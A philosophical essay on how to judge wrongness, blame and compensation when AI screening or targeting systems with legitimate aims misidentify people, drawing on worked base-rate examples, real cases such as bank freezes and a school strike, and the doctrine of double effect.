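# Wrongness and blame when an AI system means no harm but cannot tell whom to spare

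## What it means to aim at nothing wrong and still hit the wrong people

Many AI systems separate cases that someone may act on from cases that everyone should leave alone. Banks use them to stop payments that look like fraud, and armed forces use them to find targets. All such systems make mistakes, and some of the mistakes harm people nobody meant to harm, such as honest customers or civilians. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much the lack of intent matters. The doctrine of double effect treats intended harm more strictly than harm that was only foreseen, while liability in negligence depends on how careful someone was.

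A system's aim is its purpose, such as stopping fraud. Its discrimination is how well it tells proper targets from everyone else. The Congressional Research Service (2007) used the verb in this sense when it noted that polygraph tests can "discriminate lying from truth telling at rates well above chance". Unequal treatment of social groups is a separate matter, best called group discrimination, though a system that tells cases apart badly may be even worse at it for some groups. Aim and discrimination vary independently. For example, a secret police force could have a vile aim and software that identifies dissidents almost without error. The moral questions are harder when the aim is decent but the discrimination is poor.

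On 28 February 2026, American missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives the death toll as at least 175, most of them children. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, officers had generated the coordinates from old intelligence data that still listed the building as part of the military base next door. On that preliminary account, they were aiming at a base. AI's role is less clear. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, has a headline much stronger than its evidence. It relays a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review found over-reliance on AI to be one of several causes, along with outdated imagery and staff cuts.

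### One screening system, two thresholds

Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are proper targets. It correctly flags 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other cases. It therefore flags 950 targets and 9,990 of the 999,000 other cases. Those 9,990 are false positives, cases that the system treats as proper targets although they are not. About 91% of the 10,940 flags are errors.

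The cause is the base rate, the share of proper targets among all the cases. One per cent of a very large group outnumbers 95% of a very small one. If half of the million cases were targets, the same system would flag 475,000 rightly and 5,000 wrongly, so only about 1% of its flags would be errors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through similar sums for lie detectors. In its example, 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and the test is more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in the field. If the test were set to catch 16 of the 20, about 1,600 of the 9,980 loyal employees would also fail it. Across the values the Council examined, the base rate mattered far more than the test's accuracy or the strictness of its setting.

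Strictness is nonetheless the easiest thing for a user to change. The software typically gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose the deployer, the person or organisation that decides to use the system in a particular setting, raises the threshold. The system now catches 70% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
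|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 950 | 700 |
| Targets missed | 50 | 300 |
| False positives | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 91% | 59% |
| False positives for each target flagged | 10.5 | 1.4 |

The strict setting spares 8,991 people and misses 250 more targets, or about 36 people spared for each extra target missed. As the National Research Council points out, moving the threshold always reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so reducing both requires a more accurate system.

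Real systems can do far better than this invented one. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reported in a 2026 briefing that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25 were correct, at a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten false alerts came out of 3.1 million scanned faces, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. About one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert, so the base rate was probably close to the one in the example, though it may have been higher because nobody counts the wanted people the cameras missed. The main difference is the false positive rate, which was about 0.0003% instead of 1%. Eight of the ten people wrongly matched were black or from other ethnic minorities, which raises the question of group discrimination, but ten cases are too few to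 settle it.

### A frozen account and a strike

The harm a false positive does depends on how people act on the flag. London officers discarded four of those ten false alerts before approaching anyone and spoke to the other six people for less than five minutes each. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail after a bank investigator's facial recognition search returned her name and Maryland police obtained warrants for her arrest. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* recounts that nobody had checked whether she could have been there. The software made the same kind of error in both cases, and the outcomes differed because of the checks people made before they acted.

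If each flag in the worked example freezes a bank account, the loose setting stops 950 fraudsters and locks 9,990 honest customers out of their money. Some freezes are only a nuisance. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer whose bank blocked her over a $1,000 payment and restored her access the next morning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, warned that others last for weeks or months, according to Grant's *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB* (2024).

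The length of the freeze changes which threshold makes sense. If a night without access costs an honest customer $50 in trouble, and the looser setting freezes 36 honest customers for each extra fraudster it catches, that setting is worth having if each extra fraud would have cost more than about $1,800. If the freeze lasts a month and costs the customer $2,000, the figure rises to about $72,000. A bank that can unfreeze accounts quickly can therefore justify a looser threshold than a slower bank, even if both run the same software.

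If each flag triggers a strike that kills one person, the loose setting kills 950 proper targets and 9,990 other people, while the strict setting kills 700 proper targets and 999 others. On a bare count of lives, the loose setting is better than the strict one only if each of the 250 extra targets would otherwise have killed about 36 people. The strict setting is better than using no system at all only if each target would have killed at least 1.4. Under many moral views, killing people who are not proper targets would need much more justification than that.

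An army would need figures of this kind to defend its setting. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, had made strikes more accurate or less harmful. This leaves the claim that Maven improved discrimination between combatants and civilians unsupported. It does not prove that the programme made things worse, and civilian deaths can rise for reasons unrelated to software.

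### Permissibility, blame and repair

When people ask whose fault such a harm was, they often mix three questions: whether the act was permissible, whether anyone is to blame, and who must pay for the damage or repair it. Blame here means that the conduct shows too little regard for others and that people may hold it against someone. The three questions can have different answers.

Suppose a doctor's patient has a dangerous infection, and all the evidence favours a certain drug. She gives it, and the patient dies of an allergy that no test could have detected. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that "wrong" has several senses in such a case. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative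 sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and whose beliefs were true. Giving the drug was wrong relative to the facts, since it killed the patient, but right relative to the evidence.

Nobody should blame her, and courts reason similarly. Australian Emergency Law's *Emergency decision making harm and negligence* (2020) discusses a drug that blinds a patient with an allergy. The legal question is whether the practitioner acted reasonably from their position at the time, given the good the drug does, how common the allergy is, and how often it leads to blindness. The patient's loss does not by itself prove negligence. Parfit also describes the reverse case, in which a doctor gives a treatment that he justifiably believes will almost certainly kill the patient, but it saves him. The doctor did no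 harm, yet he is plainly open to blame. Kant International (2011), a philosophy blog, suggests that blame depends mainly on what the agent believed.

Philosophers disagree about whether "wrong" really has all these senses. The Philosophers' Magazine considers the simpler proposal that the word has one meaning and people just ask what is wrong "given" the facts or "given" the evidence. It rejects that too, because no limited set of facts settles what someone ought to do when everything else is left unspecified. The doctor's case still needs both descriptions, whichever theory of the word is right.

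A deployer's position differs from hers. She had no reason to think that this drug would kill this patient, but the deployer in the worked example knows beforehand that thousands of flags will be false, without knowing which. The philosopher Frank Jackson describes a closer case, which Mason examines in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013). Jill, a physician, can treat a skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. Jackson concludes that Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better. Mason agrees, arguing that morality requires people to account for uncertainty where they can when they rank their options. The philosopher Fred Feldman maintains that the right treatment is whichever would in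 fact be best, but neither Jill nor a deployer could use that view to choose.

In the worked example, if the flag is the only evidence, a flagged person has about a 9% chance of being a proper target at the loose setting and about a 41% chance at the strict one. A 9% chance of fraud may well justify holding a payment until the customer confirms it. But killing on a flag alone, at either setting, means killing someone who is probably not a target. Unless the stakes are enormous, that is wrong relative to the evidence, whoever the victim turns out to be. So the doctor's defence is not open to everyone who hits the wrong person by mistake, and it may not be open in the Minab case. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old target data, for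 the sake of "expediency". If the sources are right, people could have caught the error.

In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) distinguish harming someone, or setting back their interests, from wronging them, or treating them unjustly. A cancer screen that gives a false positive may harm a patient without wronging her, and they hold that such harms still require remedies. They also cite the view that a harm does not by itself oblige anyone to make reparation. Both claims can be true, but then a demand for payment needs a further reason, such as that the deployer gains from the screening and the patient did not choose its error rate.

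A British case shows how far the three answers can differ. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, matched travel records against Child Benefit claims (a technique that need not involve AI) to find claimants who seemed to have left the country, and suspended their payments while it made enquiries. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimates that 38% of the cases in this first rollout were confirmed as ineligible, while 59% proved eligible or dropped out after a payroll check. That is about the same share of errors as at the strict setting above.

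The auditors did not object to using the data and urged HMRC to keep trying such methods, but they criticized how HMRC had gone about it. A pilot had included a payroll check before any payment stopped. HMRC moved that check to the end of the process because its temporary staff were too inexperienced to do it, and it did not formally assess the risk. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. American regulators demanded far more from Bank of America, whose fraud filter had automatically frozen unemployment benefits during the pandemic. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, on top of the fines the bank had to compensate customers who had gone without their money, which the regulator expected to total hundreds of millions of dollars.

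### The system, its designers and its deployer

Of the three candidates for these judgements, the system itself is the least promising. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) allow that an AI system can have a task and cause a harm. They deny that it can be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, and they note that no legal system treats AI as a legal person. Inquiries into blame and liability must therefore turn to people and institutions. On this account, people and institutions that helped to cause a harm are blameworthy only if they also had control, could reasonably have foreseen the harm and failed to meet some duty or standard of care.

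The designers of an AI system choose its training data and scoring method, and so largely determine how well it can tell cases apart at any given threshold. They are also well placed to measure and disclose its errors. The deployer decides where to use the system, which fixes the base rate, and what happens to a person after a flag. Either may set the threshold. In the worked example, a designer could give a bank and an army the same software and documentation, and the army's decisions would account for nearly everything that makes its use so much worse. One organization can also fill both roles, as when a bank builds its own fraud filter.

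## The doctrine of double effect

People who deploy a system that makes mistakes can often say truthfully that they never intended the harm. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to judge how much that defence is worth. In outline, it holds that someone may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing it as a means to the same good would be wrong. A side effect here is a result that is neither the agent's goal nor a means to it.

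### Aquinas on self-defence

Augustine had taught that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas defended a more permissive view in the Summa Theologica, in the article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, available in English from the online library CCEL. He writes that one act can have two effects, and that its moral character depends on the effect the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life. The attacker's death is outside his intention, so the act is lawful. Aquinas adds that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, even if his intention is good.

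Scholars disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), reports Vicente Alonso's 1937 conclusion that Aquinas let the defender choose the attacker's death as a means and only forbade him to seek it for its own sake. If so, Aquinas did not hold the modern doctrine. Mangan, a Jesuit theologian, replies that in the same article Aquinas allows soldiers to intend to kill for the common good. There the killing is a means, so "intend" must cover means as well as ends.

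The next article in the Summa concerns people who kill by accident, and it comes closer to the problem of a faulty screening system. It discusses Lamech, who in Jewish tradition killed a man he had mistaken for a wild animal. Aquinas does not excuse the mistake, because Lamech took too little care. On this view, someone who causes a death while doing something lawful is guilty only if they failed to take due care.

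### Mangan's four conditions

Later theologians turned these remarks into a general rule. Mangan gives much of the credit to the Salmanticenses, a group of Carmelite theologians at Salamanca, for a treatise begun in 1647. His own formulation has become one of the standard ones. Someone may do a thing that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
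2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The condition on the act itself rules out justifying an inherently wrong act by its good results. The condition on intention concerns what the agent is trying to bring about. Another standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes from a Catholic reference work, adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The condition on means applies to people who regret a harm but need it for their plan. Mangan observes that this condition makes part of the condition on intention redundant, since anyone who may not intend an evil even as a means may certainly not intend it for its own sake.

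Proportionality is the least exact of the four conditions. The Salmanticenses held that the reason for acting must be stronger when the harm is graver, more certain, more closely tied to the act, or harder to prevent once the act is under way. They thought it impossible to give more specific general rules.

According to Cavanaugh (1997), in *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect*, Aquinas was judging a defender who risks an attacker's life, whereas modern versions of the doctrine concern inevitable harm. The deployer of a screening system is in both positions, because any one person faces only a risk of error, but some errors are practically certain across a million cases.

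### The two bombers

The standard example compares two pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory and foresees that the blast will kill civilians who live nearby. Suppose each raid is certain to kill 100 civilians and will shorten the war by the same amount.

Bombing a factory is a legitimate act of war, so the tactical bomber satisfies the condition on the act itself. Whether the terror bomber satisfies it depends on how his act is described, because dropping bombs is neutral in itself but attacking civilians is not. Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, argues that the condition concerns the type of act, and that evil types are easy to find. If attacking civilians is one of them, the terror bomber already fails on this condition.

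The condition on intention separates the pilots more clearly. Both want to end the war, but the terror bomber also intends the civilian deaths, as his way of ending it. This also breaks the rule against using the bad effect as a means, because the deaths are supposed to demoralize the enemy. If all the civilians happened to be away that night, his raid would fail, but the tactical bomber's would still succeed, and the tactical bomber would have every reason to be glad they were away.

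Proportionality does not distinguish the two raids, because their harms and benefits are equal. It still limits the tactical bomber, who may perhaps kill 100 civilians to destroy an important factory but not to destroy a store of spare boots.

### Why using people might be worse

If equal numbers die, defenders of the doctrine need to explain why intention matters. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, answers from natural law theory, which forbids intentional damage to basic human goods such as life. She argues that people's choices shape their characters in a way that the side effects they accept do not, and that people control their choices more fully than the consequences. She adds that nobody could obey an absolute ban on foreseen damage, because every choice neglects some good. For example, someone who stays at home to write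 a paper may hurt the friends who invited her to dinner. This last argument is a good reason not to ban all harmful side effects, but it does not show that a foreseen death matters less than an intended one.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn offered a secular version of the doctrine without absolute prohibitions. He distinguished two ways of harming people (quoted in Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, *Quinn on Double Effect*, 1993). In direct harmful agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement contributes to the harm. In indirect harmful agency, either he intends nothing of that kind for them, or what he intends does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber's plan involves the civilians, while the tactical bomber would fly the same mission if the district were empty.

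Direct agency does not require the agent to intend the harm itself. Quinn could therefore condemn a terror bomber who insisted that he needed the civilians only to seem dead until the war ended. (How close a harm must be to someone's means before it counts as intended is a large problem of its own.)

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that direct agency is harder to justify because the agent, besides causing harm, presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. Quinn finds that presumption morally offensive. The tactical bomber does terrible things to the factory's neighbours, but he does not treat them as there for him to use. On Quinn's account, direct agency is not always wrong, but it needs a larger benefit to justify it than the same harm would need if it came about indirectly.

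Quinn's definition of direct harmful agency has some odd results. Fischer and colleagues imagine Jack, who wants to ask Mary out without Sam listening. He lies to get Sam to leave the library for a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan, violated his right not to be deceived, and so contributed to his death. The definition counts this as direct harmful agency, though Jack neither wanted nor foresaw the death. One could repair the definition by limiting it to foreseen harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different problem. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient also involves that patient directly, so if the patient dies, the surgeon's agency was direct. Most people think the operation is permissible, so something other than Quinn's distinction has to explain why.

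### Walzer's demand for care

The political theorist Michael Walzer thought the traditional conditions excused soldiers too easily. His *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) retells a story from the memoirs of Frank Richards, who fought in the First World War. Richards and his comrades were clearing a village by throwing bombs into cellars, some of which sheltered civilians. At one cellar, he and another man shouted down twice and heard nothing. They were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. She and her family had been too frightened to answer.

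Walzer thinks the traditional doctrine would have let Richards throw the bomb without shouting first. Clearing cellars was legitimate, civilian deaths did not serve his purpose, and over many cellars the military gains might well have balanced the deaths. Shouting was also dangerous, since any German soldiers below could have come up firing. Yet Walzer thinks that by shouting, Richards did only what people should expect of a soldier. He therefore expands the doctrine's condition on intention, so that the agent must aim only at the acceptable effect and must also try to reduce the foreseen harm, "accepting costs to himself".

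Many soldiers can die in an effort to spare civilians. In 1943 the British and Norwegians sent commandos against the heavy water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, because an air raid was more likely to hurt civilians. By Walzer's account, 34 men died in the first attempt, and a second succeeded without casualties. When the plant resumed production under heavier guard, American aircraft bombed it and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. Walzer accepts the bombing. He limits the risk soldiers must take to roughly the point where any more would almost certainly doom the operation or make its losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

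This duty to take care is separate from proportionality. Walzer notes that even after the attackers have taken every possible care, an attack may kill too many civilians for the value of its target, and they must then call it off. When the target is worth the expected deaths, they must still take care to reduce them.

### Applying the conditions to a system that discriminates badly

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that any plausible version of the doctrine includes a duty to minimise harm as well as a test of proportionality. A harm is therefore not permissible merely because nobody intended it, though the doctrine is often misread that way. For example, an earlier version of the entry says that doctors may not treat the pain of kidney stones or childbirth with potentially lethal doses of opiates, even if they intend only to relieve the pain, because the benefit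 is too small for the risk and safer treatments exist.

These two requirements matter far more than the condition on intention when a system tells cases apart badly. Suppose an army uses the screening system from the worked example on a million people, including 1,000 proper targets, and follows every flag with a lethal strike. Assume for now that the people it kills by mistake count as side effects, though this is open to doubt. The table adds two cases to the original settings. In the first, the system flags 1% of people at random. In the second, analysts check each flag made at the strict setting. They clear nine in ten of the false positives but wrongly clear one in twenty of the proper targets.

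| | Proper targets killed | Other people killed | Others killed per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 10 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Loose setting | 950 | 9,990 | 10.5 |
| Strict setting | 700 | 999 | 1.4 |
| Strict setting with a check | 665 | 100 | 0.15 |

In all four cases, the army could say that it meant to kill only proper targets and that the other deaths did not help its plan. Few people would believe this if the system's flags were random, but the condition on intention does not require any particular level of accuracy, so an army with a sincere aim satisfies it as fully with a very inaccurate system as with a good one.

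Proportionality does distinguish the cases. Killing 999 other people for each target is indefensible on almost any view, and killing 10.5 for each target could be justified only by extraordinary stakes. The Salmanticenses' factors make the army's strikes harder to justify, since the deaths of other people are nearly certain across a population of a million and nobody can reverse a strike.

The duty to minimise applies even to an army that has passed the proportionality test. Suppose each proper target would otherwise have killed five people. At the strict setting without a check, the strikes prevent 3,500 deaths and kill 999 people who were not targets. Counting only lives, the campaign is worthwhile. But the check would spare 899 of those people and miss 35 more targets, who would go on to kill 175. If each check takes two hours, the 1,699 flags need about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years'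 work for one analyst. An army that refused to fund this work would violate Walzer's condition, even though it intended no civilian deaths and saved lives on balance.

Richards's shout was a check of this kind. He could not tell from the top of the steps who was in the cellar, so he accepted some danger to find out. HMRC did the opposite in its Child Benefit cases by moving the payroll check from before payments were suspended to the end of the process. The stakes were much lower, but the families suffered from the lack of an earlier check.

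Comparing deaths in this way simplifies what some defenders mean by proportionality. Moschella denies that it is a utilitarian sum, because she thinks that basic goods have no common measure. She argues that trolley problems hide this by making the potential victims anonymous and alike. If a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, the sum looks less decisive when the one is the bystander's eight-year-old daughter and the five are escaped murderers. Her theory also treats arbitrarily favouring one group's good over another's as unfair. Walzer similarly insists that German civilians had the same rights as French ones. An army that would never accept a given error rate among its own citizens would therefore have to explain why it accepts that rate among foreigners.

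### Do the other conditions do all the work?

Critics see this reliance on other considerations as a reason to give up the doctrine. Nancy Davis argued in 1984, and Alison McIntyre in 2001, that proportionality is too vague to justify anything by itself. Once someone states the specific principles that make a harm permissible in a given case, those principles provide the whole justification. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McIntyre develops the objection through the familiar case of a doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain with drugs that may hasten death. The doctor is justified because the patient is terminally ill and urgently needs relief, death is near, and the patient or a proxy consents. Consent is not a matter of weighing harms against benefits. The case also rests on a factual mistake, because palliative care specialists agree that opioids, properly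 used, rarely suppress breathing.

McIntyre similarly points out that philosophers who approve of tactical bombing seldom mention any duty to warn civilians or move them away, though the law of war requires such precautions where circumstances permit. She suggests that the standard cases may have nothing in common except that each is an exception to a general ban on killing.

Moschella replies that critics consider the doctrine apart from the natural law theory that gives it a purpose. She compares them to someone who is puzzled by Newton's formula for force but knows no other physics. In natural law theory, some kinds of intentional harm are always wrong, and the doctrine explains why that absolute rule does not cover side effects. Moschella thus answers the charge that the distinction is arbitrary, at least for readers who accept absolute prohibitions, but she does not answer the point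 about the dying patient, where consent and medical need would justify the treatment whatever one thought about intention.

The doctrine's defenders have a stronger case when it forbids something. If the two bombers kill equally many people for equal gains and take equal care, only their intentions can explain why the terror bomber acts worse. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, whose criticism Moschella reports, thinks the usual examples are not matched this carefully. When he holds everything constant except the agent's intention, he sees no difference in permissibility. T. M. Scanlon also calls the doctrine's appeal illusory. Moschella takes its persistent appeal, despite many supposed refutations, as a reason to reconsider the theory behind it, but that appeal would be weak evidence for any theory if it came from badly matched examples.

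Most screening systems can be judged without settling the dispute over whether the duty to check is part of the doctrine or separate from it. An army that skips an easy check is at fault either way. The dispute matters more when a deployer has taken all reasonable care and claims that the remaining deaths are easier to justify because they were side effects.

### The Knobe effect

Another objection is that people may decide what counts as a side effect only after deciding whether the act was wrong. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes an experiment in which 78 people in a Manhattan park each read one of two stories about a company chairman. In both, a vice-president proposes a new programme that will raise profits. In one story the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman answers that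 he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much money as possible. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but of those who read about the benefit, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 other people stories about a lieutenant who sends a squad to take a hill and does not care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not moved them out intentionally. Across the two experiments, people assigned an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harmful cases but only 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones. Researchers have since repeated the finding in other cases, cultures and age groups, according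 to the overview *The Knobe Effect*.

This is awkward for anyone who uses ordinary judgements about intention to support the doctrine. If people call a harm intentional partly because they disapprove of it, they cannot cite the intention as an independent reason for disapproving. In McIntyre's example, someone diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many readers will feel that this person intended the workman's death but would not say so of someone who diverted the same trolley to save five people, even though the death is no more a means in the first case than in the second.

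The experiments do not refute the doctrine, though. Knobe warns that ordinary language is not the final authority, and he asked whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", not whether the chairman aimed at the harm or used it as a means. The philosopher Richard Holton offers a further explanation, which the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises. A person can violate a norm just by knowingly breaking it, but complying with a norm requires intending to comply. The asymmetry could then reflect how norms work rather than a bias about intention.

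Defenders can avoid the problem by defining intention strictly, as Moschella does, to include only the agent's end and the means in his plan. By that definition the chairman did not intend the damage. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that too narrow a view of intended means can make the traditional doctrine "limitlessly permissive". But the strict definition does not excuse the chairman, because he shows no interest in a less harmful way to make the same profit. He would therefore fail the duty to minimise harm even if the damage was only a side effect.

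## Why a mistaken target is not a side effect

The cases that made the doctrine of double effect famous give little support to an army that strikes everyone its screening system flags and might call the innocent people it kills a side effect. In one case, a tactical bomber pilot aims at a factory and kills people who live near it. In another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a surgeon performs a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman with cancer and foresees that the fetus will die. The pilot and the surgeon are both acting on something other than the victims, and they would do exactly the same if the victims were not there.

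A false positive differs from a side effect. Suppose the system flags a woman who has nothing to do with the war, and an operator sends a missile to her house because she is there. If she runs, he will send another after her, whereas the tactical bomber would be glad to see the factory's neighbours escape. She is a mistaken target, meaning that the operator attacks her because he takes her for a legitimate one.

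Yet he had no wish to kill an innocent person, if "innocent" means only that someone is not a proper target. This creates a puzzle for anyone who sorts harms into intended and unintended ones:

1. The operator intends to kill this woman.
2. This woman is innocent.
3. The operator does not intend to kill an innocent person.

All three statements seem true, but the first two seem to rule out the last.

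### Intention under a description

The usual solution comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, which has several true descriptions and is intentional under some of them but not others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a person and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his own father.

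It follows that one true description can't always replace another in a statement about what someone intends. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, imagines that Marcus kills Cicero to spare Tully, whom he takes to be a different writer, the competition. Cicero and Tully were the same man. Marcus's intention to kill Cicero explains what he did, but an intention to kill Tully would contradict his aim of helping Tully.

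"The operator intends to kill an innocent person" therefore has two readings. It is true if it means that there is someone innocent whom he intends to kill, but false if it means that killing an innocent person is part of his plan. His case differs from that of the terror bomber, who needs civilian victims and so fits both readings, and from that of the tactical bomber, who on the standard account fits neither.

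Criminal law has a similar difficulty. *Examining Intent through the Lens of Complicity* (2015) contrasts two ways of framing a defendant's intent, as directed at a specific object or at any object of a certain type. The choice matters when a gunman misses and hits someone else, or mistakes someone else for his target. A court could convict him of the harm he caused on the type-oriented view, but not on the object-specific view. For a soldier who mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the result would also depend on how broadly the court drew the type, because he intended to kill a human being but not a civilian.

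Anscombe's point removes the contradiction, but it does not make the woman's death a side effect. Although the operator was wrong about who she was, he knew he was killing her and intended to do so.

### Bennett's bomber and the closeness problem

If what people intend depends on how it is described, they can try to choose a flattering description. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this difficulty famous with an example from his Oxford lectures, *Morality and Consequences* (1980). A terror bomber says he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over, since his plan would still work if they miraculously got up again afterwards. He therefore claims to intend only the appearance of death, and merely to foresee that the civilians will really die.

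If this excuse works, almost any killer can use it. Fischer and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him. The explorers trapped inside blast him out with dynamite, then say they never wanted to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot found this ridiculous, but she admitted that defenders of double effect would struggle to say how close a harm must be to someone's aim to count as part of it. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

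FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, first asks how Bennett's bomber plans to make people seem dead. The obvious answer is that he plans to kill them, so their deaths are one of his means. The bomber can reply that he intends only to hit them with enough force to make them look dead. To block this reply, FitzPatrick distinguishes causing a harm from constituting it. Diverting a trolley causes a death further down the track. But when the explorers blow the man to bits, the explosion constitutes his being killed, so they cannot aim to blow him to bits without aiming to kill him. FitzPatrick applies this test only where the agent knows of the connection and the connection is natural, not a product of human rules.

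If a woman cuts an attacker to escape and he bleeds to death the next day, the cut causes his death but does not constitute it. FitzPatrick thinks she need not have intended the death, even if she foresaw it. Many cases fall between this one and the dynamite case, and he accepts that the test gives no clear answer in some of them.

Under FitzPatrick's test, killing the flagged woman and killing an innocent person are as close as two things can be, since she is the innocent person. Only the operator's ignorance keeps him from meeting the test for intending an innocent person's death. But ignorance comes in degrees. An operator who fires on a flag from the loose setting in the earlier example, with no other evidence, does not know that the person is innocent, but he should think it very likely. It would be odd if he had as good an excuse as someone with no reason for doubt.

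Warren Quinn hoped to avoid the closeness problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further his purpose. The operator does involve the woman in this way. He foresees that the strike will kill her, and it violates her rights, so Quinn's definition seems to put her with the terror bomber's victims. But Quinn's explanation of why such agency is especially bad fits her case less well, because the terror bomber presumes that civilians are available for his use, while the operator thinks he is removing a threat.

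Under Quinn's definition, whether a harm is direct also depends heavily on how an attack goes wrong. Fischer and colleagues describe a terror bomber who aims at a school, misses and hits a hospital. What he intended for the schoolchildren never happened, and he intended nothing for the patients, so the definition classes the harm as indirect. They find this implausible, because his motives are as bad as if he had hit the school. A similar problem arises when the attackers mean to hit a legitimate target. If a missile aimed at a military base drifts and destroys a school, the deaths are indirect. If it lands on coordinates that wrongly mark the school as part of the base, as the preliminary account of the Minab strike suggests happened there, the deaths are direct. People did choose that building in the second case, which is a real difference. But if the attackers were equally careless in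 both cases, it is hard to believe that the parents in the first case have much less to complain about.

Pruss offers another repair, which looks at what an agent accomplishes as well as what he intends. Pruss defines an accomplishment as whatever in the world fulfils the agent's plan, under any description. He imagines a magnate who will save a million people from famine if you enter his zoo at night and shoot the first mammal you see. You shoot the first mammal you see, which is the zookeeper. The zookeeper's death fulfils your plan to kill a mammal, so you have accomplished the death of a human being, even if you cared only about killing a mammal. Pruss holds that this makes the act wrong.

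Pruss then considers an honest mistake. Fred hears a noisy animal next door, takes it for a rat and puts chlorine gas under the door, but the animal is his neighbour Jennifer. Pruss concludes that Fred acted wrongly but, provided his ignorance was not his own fault, is not culpable for killing her, though he may be culpable for reckless endangerment. This is better than having to choose only between "intended" and "side effect", because Pruss can hold that something wrong happened to Jennifer without making Fred a murderer.

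A footnote complicates the verdict. If Fred planned to stop the noise by killing a rat, his plan failed, and he may not have accomplished Jennifer's death at all. If he did not care what the animal was, his plan succeeded, and he is guilty of not caring what he killed. Similarly, an army that plans to kill combatants fails whenever it kills someone else, but an army that plans to strike whoever the system flags succeeds every time, and at the loose setting it accomplishes the deaths of 9,990 innocent people. An army that records every completed strike as a success, without checking who died, acts as if it had the second plan.

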